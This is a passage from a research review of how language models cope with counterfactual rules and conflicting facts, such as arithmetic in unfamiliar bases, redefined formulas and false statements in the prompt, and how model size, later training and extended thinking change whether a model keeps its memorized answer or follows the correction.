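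|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but got most base-9 additions wrong. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. This suggests that practice with a base mattered more than how close it was to base 10. Worked examples in the same base removed most of the gap.

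Anyone who repeats this test should leave out additions that need no carrying. For example, 23 + 14 is 37 in both base 9 and base 10, so a model that ignores the instruction still gets it right. An early Claude model that answered without step-by-step instructions scored 99.8% in base 10 and only 0.2% in base 9, so Wu and colleagues seem to have avoided such cases.

Newer models are much better at calculating in an unfamiliar base, but still not reliable. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open reasoning models, including Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, on numbers of one to ten digits. The base-7 addition prompt gave the digits as 0 to 6 and instructed the model to carry 1 when a sum reached 7. The multiplication prompt gave similar instructions. Each model attempted each problem 32 times.

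Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, but on average 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts. Failures could rise sharply as the numbers got longer. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 failed on 6% of three-digit multiplications and 74% of four-digit ones. The figures don't show how many wrong answers came from using base 10 rather than from other mistakes.

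### Redefining a formula in the problem

Number bases are a real convention that appears in models' training data, but *CogMath* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes a test with rules that no textbook contains. One problem asks for the area of a rectangle 7 inches wide and four times as long, assuming that area is length plus width. The answer is then 35 instead of 196. Other problems define the area of a triangle as four times the sum of its sides, or "half" as one third.

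The researchers had GPT-4 write these redefinitions for existing problems and tested seven models. The problems came from GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MATH (secondary-school competition problems) and Chinese exercise books. Another test changed only the numbers in a problem. This is a useful control, since memorizing the original problem could also cause a model to fail on the rewritten one.

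| Model and problem set | Original | New numbers | Redefined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.4 | 92.1 | 79.2 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 83.8 | 79.2 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 92.2 | 87.3 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4, MATH | 75.8 | 63.2 | 61.1 |
| GPT-3.5, MATH | 48.2 | 45.7 | 37.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH | 61.5 | 53.1 | 46.7 |

On GSM8K, redefining a rule lowered scores by 13 to 20 points more than changing the numbers did, but on MATH the difference was only 2 to 8 points. Changing the numbers in MATH problems lowered GPT-4's score nearly as much as redefining a rule did, so most of its 15-point drop was probably not caused by a conflict with what it had learned.

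These scores also don't show whether a model kept the old rule, because they count all wrong answers the same way. In the rectangle problem, an answer of 196 would mean that the model had used the ordinary formula, while 34 would suggest a slip in adding 28 and 7.

The answer key is another weakness, because GPT-4 wrote it by solving the redefined problems. Human checkers judged 95.2% of a sample of these answers correct, yet GPT-4 scored only 79.2% and 61.1% when it took the test. GPT-4 was told to work step by step when writing the key, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, since the same instruction hardly changed its overall test results. The sample may have been easier than the test, or the checkers may have missed errors.

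This matters most for strong models. DeepSeek-R1 solved 98.2% of the original MATH problems, far more than GPT-4. When the researchers redefined a rule in problems that DeepSeek-R1 had solved, it was marked correct on 61.7% of the altered versions. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct, with the error in the answer key.

A worked example of another redefined problem raised scores on this test by at most 5.5 points. The examples in base 9 helped GPT-4 far more, probably because they showed the same rule it had to use. It may therefore help to show a changed formula in use.

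*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) provides further evidence that models fall back on familiar solutions. It reports that Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's o3, given slightly altered competition problems and logic puzzles, sometimes solved the familiar version instead, even when they had understood the changed condition. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested newer models on open-ended questions about imaginary situations. GPT-5.5 scored highest (64.62), followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (59.11). The models did better on scientific and technical situations than on others, but the questions were not mathematics problems, so the scores are little evidence of how models handle changed formulas.

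### Training a model on wrong arithmetic

In *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a changed rule into the weights instead of stating it in the prompt. They fine-tuned open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 examples of arithmetic that contradicted the ordinary rules. The training text contained calculations in symbols and in words, such as "42 plus 14", but no stories. They then tested whether the models would apply the new arithmetic to word problems.

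The first experiment exchanged the digits. In one version, 1 became 2, 2 became 3 and so on, up to 9, which became 1, while 0 stayed the same. Under this code, "33 × 4 = 77" is correct because it stands for 22 × 3 = 66. The models scored over 90% on new calculations of this kind and generally over 80% on word problems.

A model could pass this test by translating the digits, calculating as usual and translating the answer back. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the operations as well:

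| Operation | New rule | Example with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | a + b + k | 4 + 6 = 13 |
| Subtraction | a − b − k | 9 − 4 = 2 |
| Multiplication | a × b × k | 4 × 6 = 72 |
| Division | a / b / k | 24 / 4 = 2 |

Suppose a farmer has 4 cows and buys 6 more. A model that has learned the new addition should answer 13. It has to recognize which operation the story describes rather than add 3 to every answer, because subtraction now gives a result 3 lower than usual.

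The models mostly did this, but they differed widely on a more complicated rule. When a + b meant a² + b, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 20 points lower on word problems than on plain calculations, and Llama-3.2-3B's was 62 points lower.

Chen and colleagues infer that models "first abstract, then reason". On this account, a model turns the story about cows into a calculation and then uses the same arithmetic it uses for "4 + 6". Training that changes the arithmetic therefore changes the answers to both problems. The models had to answer without written steps, so they could not write "4 + 6 =" and complete a line they had practised. The inference is reasonable, but the remaining gaps suggest the models didn't always work this way.

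The choice of layers to train also mattered. When the researchers kept the last layers of Phi-3 fixed, the model still learned the calculations but did much worse on word problems, and the difference eventually reached 80 points.

This result is much better than fine-tuning achieved in TRACK, but these models were trained on thousands of examples of one rule rather than on a single sentence. The experiment shows that a model can learn a rule from many applications. It did not test whether training on the sentence "addition now adds 3 to the result" would have the same effect.

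The new arithmetic also applied everywhere, so the models never had to distinguish when it applied. Yamin and colleagues found that small transformers had trouble making that distinction. A rule meant for one case, such as a 360-day year for a single bond contract, usually belongs in the prompt, so that the model doesn't use it for everything else. Fine-tuning also made the models somewhat worse at everyday conversation.

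### When the model has the rule and still fails

To solve a mathematics problem, a model has to know the relevant facts, choose a method and carry out every step correctly. For example, a model can know that Pythagoras's theorem gives the long side of a right-angled triangle and still not know which triangle to draw.

Repeated attempts can show whether a model lacks a rule or fails to carry it out. The smallest model that Liu, Wang and colleagues tested solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on its first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. Such an addition has several hundred possible answers, so guessing can't explain the improvement. The model had the rule but often made mistakes in using it, so restating the rule would give it nothing new. The same model never solved a base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, and we can't tell from its scores whether it misunderstood the method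 or just made too many mistakes.

Errors accumulate in long calculations as they do in multi-hop questions, but over many more steps. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand takes nine single-digit multiplications, while multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100. If a model gets each one right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all nine right 91% of the time and all 100 right 37% of the time.

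Models also struggle with ordinary arithmetic, where no rule has changed. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models without long reasoning did very well on addition and very poorly on multiplication and division. Models did better when they could reason at length, but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. Liu, Wang and colleagues stopped each attempt at 10,240 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longer multiplications. A model that can run a program can avoid much of this work, since it only has to express the rule correctly in code.

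Supplying a result can also appear to help when it is irrelevant to the problem. In another experiment, Liu, Wang and colleagues paired unrelated mathematics problems and tested four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the second problem of each pair. The models solved it 36.2% of the time when they saw only that problem, and 57.2% of the time when the prompt included an answer to the first. The longer prompt also told the models to think step by step, which may have produced much or all of the 21-point gain.

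A tester who adds a lemma and new instructions to a prompt could make the same mistake by crediting the lemma with the effect of the instructions. A fair comparison keeps the instructions the same and replaces the lemma with an irrelevant one of similar length.

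## How model size and later training change the outcome

The results so far show no consistent effect of model size, partly because size affects several things at once. In TRACK, the smallest Qwen model did best when it had only the facts it needed and worst with the largest pool of facts. In the tests of library changes, larger models adopted more updates, but sometimes a smaller share of their programs ran.

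### Three effects of size

A larger model has learned more facts, so a correction more often contradicts an answer it has stored. That answer may also be harder to replace. But larger models usually reason better with the facts they are given, which makes a successful correction more useful.

The table shows how these effects can combine. The figures are invented and describe 100 questions about facts that have changed since training.

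| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Has a stored, outdated answer | 20 | 80 |
| Keeps that answer despite the correction | 10 | 20 |
| Accepts the correction | 90 | 80 |
| Also answers a multi-hop question based on it | 27 | 72 |

The large model gives up three quarters of its stored answers, while the small model gives up only half. The large model still keeps twice as many old answers because it had more to begin with, which makes it look more resistant to correction. It also reasons correctly from 90% of the corrections it accepts, compared with 30% for the small model. It would have to keep 70 of its 80 old answers before the small model matched it on the multi-hop questions.

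### One false sentence and 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues measured how often models keep a memorized answer, a rate that depends on the first two effects together. They tested 31 open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They checked whether the next ten tokens contained the true answer or the false one.

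The table shows the average share of memorized answers and its rank correlation with model size. A correlation of 1 means that larger models always kept the memorized answer more often than smaller ones, and 0 means no consistent relationship.

| Kind of fact | Memorized answers | Rank correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| Official languages | 58% | 0.43 |
| World capitals | 30% | 0.48 |
| Company headquarters | 7% | 0.77 |
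| Athletes' sports | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book authors | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company founders | 7% | 0.81 |
| All six | 24% | 0.53 |

Larger models tended to keep the memorized answer more often, but many small models had no memorized answer to keep. Without any false statement in the prompt, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the books' authors correctly. When such a model repeats a false author from its prompt, this doesn't show that it favors the prompt over a memorized answer.

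The correlation was weakest for capitals and official languages, most of which models with at least 1.4 billion parameters had learned. This suggests that much of the stronger correlation for other facts comes from which facts the models had learned, not how strongly they had learned them. Results limited to the facts each model had learned would separate these two effects, but the paper doesn't report them.

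In another experiment, prompts denied a false capital, for example by saying that the capital of Poland is *not* London. Pythia-160M, the smallest model, still preferred the false capital on 97% of prompts, about the same as without "not". It was apparently copying the city name regardless of what the sentence said about it. Adding "not" lowered Pythia-12B's rate from 51% to 9%. Negated statements are therefore a useful control when testing whether a small model follows corrections or only copies words from them.

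### Families and well-known facts

The effect of size also varied by family. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, the correlation was 0.85 for the Qwen3 base models and 0.50 for Pythia, although larger Pythia models kept the memorized answer less often for company headquarters. No GPT-2 model gave the memorized answer for three of the kinds of fact, and the correlation for the other three averaged 0.20. Ministral-3 comes in only three sizes, too few for a reliable correlation.

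Fouilhé and colleagues also tested whether models are more likely to repeat a memorized fact about a country if texts mention that country often. This was clearly the case for 17 of the 31 models. Pythia-2.8B still gave the memorized capital for 18% of prompts about the least mentioned tenth of countries and 80% of those about the most mentioned tenth.

This pattern disappeared in the largest Qwen3 models. Qwen3-14B almost never gave the memorized capital, which left hardly any room for a difference between rarely and often mentioned countries. That can't explain the result for its base version, which gave the memorized capital 25% of the time for the least mentioned countries and 24% for the most mentioned. Qwen3's makers report training it on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so it may have learned even rare capitals well. It's also possible that the word counts,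 which came from a general collection of texts, don't match Qwen3's training data.

Some large models are still less likely to accept a contradicting sentence when its subject is better known. Jeripity Venkata tested whether five assistants would accept a contradicting sentence after giving their own answer. When a subject's page views were 2.7 times higher, the odds of acceptance were 31% to 36% lower for four of the assistants and about 40% lower for the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

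### A passage removes most of the size difference

The coherent passages described earlier produced gains of 1 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model and its size. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false claim, across all six kinds of fact.

| Model | One sentence | Coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Base 0.6B | 89% | 95% |
| Qwen3-Base 14B | 40% | 96% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 76% | 97% |
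| Qwen3 32B | 48% | 94% |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 3B | 67% | 71% |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 44% | 75% |

The smallest Qwen3 models followed the claim far more often than the largest when the prompt gave it in one sentence, but the rates were within three points of each other when the prompt gave a full passage. A large model that keeps its original answer after a short correction may therefore change it after a longer one.

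Lengthening a prompt with unrelated text doesn't reliably make a model follow a false statement in it. Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question about a capital. Pythia-2.8B then followed the statement 93% of the time, up from 29%, but the rate fell by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 base model. Even in Pythia-2.8B, most of the gain disappeared when the unrelated text came before the false statement. Repeating the statement once was more reliable, at least in Pythia, where it brought every size to between 85% and 97%.

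### Larger models that give up more

An earlier study, *ConflictBank* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite trend. It tested 12 models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model saw two generated passages, one supporting its stored answer and one contradicting it, and chose among four options. Within a family, larger models chose the stored answer less often. In Llama 2, the memorization ratio, which measures this tendency, fell by about 5 points from 7 to 13 billion parameters and by another 6 points at 70 billion.

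Both results can be true. Su and colleagues tested each model only on questions it could already answer, which excluded cases where a small model gave the new answer only because it had never learned the old one. Fouilhé and colleagues tested every model on every fact. In the invented example, the large model likewise keeps more old answers in total but a smaller share of the ones it had learned.

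The studies also used different prompts, and the order of the passages affected large models more. When the contradicting passage came last, the memorization ratio was 56% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 39% with 70 billion. Su and colleagues based their conclusion about size on prompts with two passages, so it may not apply to a correction given on its own.

### The largest current models

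Developers rarely publish the sizes of their largest models, so outsiders can't calculate how size affects the outcome among them. The available results don't suggest a simple trend with size. Most of the assistants that Jeripity Venkata tested accepted nearly every contradicting sentence that stood alone. In Sun and colleagues' passage-only task, GPT-5.2 lost more accuracy than the smaller models. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted false passages about as often as two open-weight models, one of which has 27 billion parameters, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted them less often.

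*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models by asking how strongly they believed a false claim, from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). GPT-4.1 wrote the claims by subtly distorting news articles. It also invented supporting evidence and revised it over several rounds to remove obvious errors. The table shows scores for the hardest claims.

| Model | Claim alone | With invented evidence | Rise |
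|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 3.39 | 1.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 3.69 | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 1.29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 1.97 |

GPT-5 started with lower belief scores for the claims than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the evidence changed its scores more. The larger Qwen2.5 model started with higher belief scores than the smaller one, and its scores changed less. Since the claims came from news articles, some may have concerned events missing from the models' training data, so the scores measure persuasion in general rather than only the loss of a stored answer.

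### Later training can push either way

Fouilhé and colleagues also compared base models with versions of the same size further trained as assistants or to reason at length. The table shows the average change in memorized answers, in percentage points. A positive figure means the later version kept more memorized answers.

| Kind of fact | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
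| World capitals | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Athletes' sports | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Book authors | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Company headquarters | +0.1 | +12.1 | −2.4 |
| Company founders | −11.1 | +17.1 | +2.8 |
| Official languages | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| All six | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

On average, later training made Qwen3 rely less on memory and Ministral-3 Instruct rely on it more, but the effect differed greatly between model sizes. For book authors, memorized answers fell by 59.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and rose by 7.2 points in the 14-billion-parameter version.

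*Rewired or Gated?* found a different effect in an older Qwen model. After instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-3B followed 22.0% of short false statements, down from 64.5%. The share fell from 67.5% to 26.3% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 87.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-3-4B. Mostly the same attention heads mattered before and after tuning, but with different strengths. Head edits developed on a base model may therefore also work on its tuned version, though probably with less effect. Suppressing five context heads lowered the share by 83 percentage points in the base Gemma model and 34 in the tuned one.

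Training data may explain some of the differences between model families. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* reports that models trained on examples with supplied text rely more on the prompt and less on memory, and developers use different mixtures of such examples. But the mixture isn't the only factor, because Goyal and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in reliance on the prompt with three different instruction-tuning datasets.

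Reinforcement learning could also push models in different directions. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models from scratch on text games in which, for example, a key normally opens a chest. The key fails 20% of the time by chance. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player needs a hammer. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that this one has after *k* failures is:

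0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

The probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is the better choice once it passes about 44%, so a good player tries the key twice before switching. Reinforcement learning changed how often the models chose the hammer from 22% to 10% after one failure, and from 56% to 77% after two. Both changes were towards the better option, even though using the key won most games.

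The result changed when the original training games rarely showed the switch. When the switch appeared in at most one of every 232 decisions made after two failures, none of 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement learning made it even rarer. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it at the one-in-232 rate. By analogy, reinforcement learning might make one model readier to accept corrections and another less ready, depending on how often each already succeeds by accepting them. Nobody appears to have tested this with documents and large models.

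### Completing a sentence and answering as an assistant

Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text to continue, without the chat-format markers that show where a user's message begins and ends. *Rewired or Gated?* did the same. Using plain text makes base and tuned models easier to compare, but people don't normally use assistants this way. This method may also miss part of the effect of tuning, since *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* found that tuned models lose some of their ability to use supplied text when the prompt uses the chat format.

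Even in plain text, the wording of the question could matter more than size or later training. After the same kind of false statement, Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital on 0.0% of prompts that ended "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and 95.0% of those that ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is". This 95-point difference is the largest in the paper. The figure of up to 80 points in its abstract comes from the Pythia models, which gave the memorized capital more often after "Of course" and the false one more often after "I learned that". In Pythia, the effect of wording grew with size, from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest.

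Prompt wording may also explain why the two studies disagree about Qwen. When the prompt ended with "The capital of Poland is", Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital 71.0% of the time. *Rewired or Gated?* used endings like this one, while Fouilhé and colleagues mainly used the question form.

### When extended thinking helps and when it leads back

The ten-token limit left no room for extended thinking, so the results for Ministral-3 Reasoning show the effect of its training rather than of thinking before an answer. TRACK's comparisons don't isolate the effect of thinking either. A better test would compare the same model with thinking switched on and off.

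*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking on 200 factual questions, each paired with a contradicting statement. In nearly 600 replies per version, Claude gave the statement's answer 284 times without thinking and 262 times with it. Gemini did so 286 times without thinking and 298 times with it. Thinking made little difference, but the prompt told both versions to reason step by step in their replies, so the experiment had no version without reasoning.

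A model's reasoning also did little to predict which answer it would choose. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two different instructions. The paired explanations had an average similarity of 0.784, close to the 0.817 for pairs whose answers agreed and far above the 0.140 for unrelated questions. For example, Claude twice described Tsutomu Seki as a Japanese astronomer who discovered comets and taught guitar, but it accepted the false claim that he was a politician in one reply and rejected it in the other. Stated confidence was somewhat more informative, because on obscure subjects, models that reported lower confidence were more likely to follow the statement.

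Thinking seems to help when a model has to work through conflicting sources. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning models generally did better than ordinary ones when the supplied evidence contained contradictions. But in some tests with contradictory texts, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost more accuracy with thinking than without it, possibly because reasoning models rely more heavily on the text they are given. That reliance would hurt accuracy when the text is misleading but help when it is a true correction.

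Wan and colleagues similarly report that a reasoning model, Qwen-turbo, was more easily persuaded by false evidence than ordinary models. However, they compared different models, and Qwen-turbo's score on the hardest claims rose by 2.02 points, only slightly more than GPT-5's 1.97.

Thinking can also change answers when the prompt contains no new fact. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) tested Qwen3 on general-knowledge questions. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, switching thinking on changed whether the answer was correct on 17.7% of questions. To test fairly whether thinking helps a model use corrections, researchers therefore also need closed-book scores with thinking on and off.

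The clearest signs of models reasoning their way back to a familiar answer come from altered problems. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 34 competition problems with a changed condition:

| | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the changed condition | 75.6% | 81.8% |
| Correct when it had recognized it | 59.1% | 49.2% |
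| Correct overall | 45.8% | 42.5% |

The reasoning model detected the change more often but was less likely to solve the problem after detecting it. The difference could be due to chance because there were so few problems, though a second set of 50 showed the same pattern. One reasoning model interpreted "permanently infertile" rabbits in a puzzle as "temporarily infertile" and solved the well-known version, in which the rabbits breed. When reasoning models produced wrong solutions, the later steps resembled the original problem's solution more than the earlier steps did.

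Reasoning before answering can help or hinder a correction, which may be because everything a model writes becomes input for its later steps. If it first writes that Starmer is prime minister, every later step can use the correction, but starting with what it learned about Sunak in training puts the old answer into the text. Models in earlier experiments were harder to correct when the old answer was already there.
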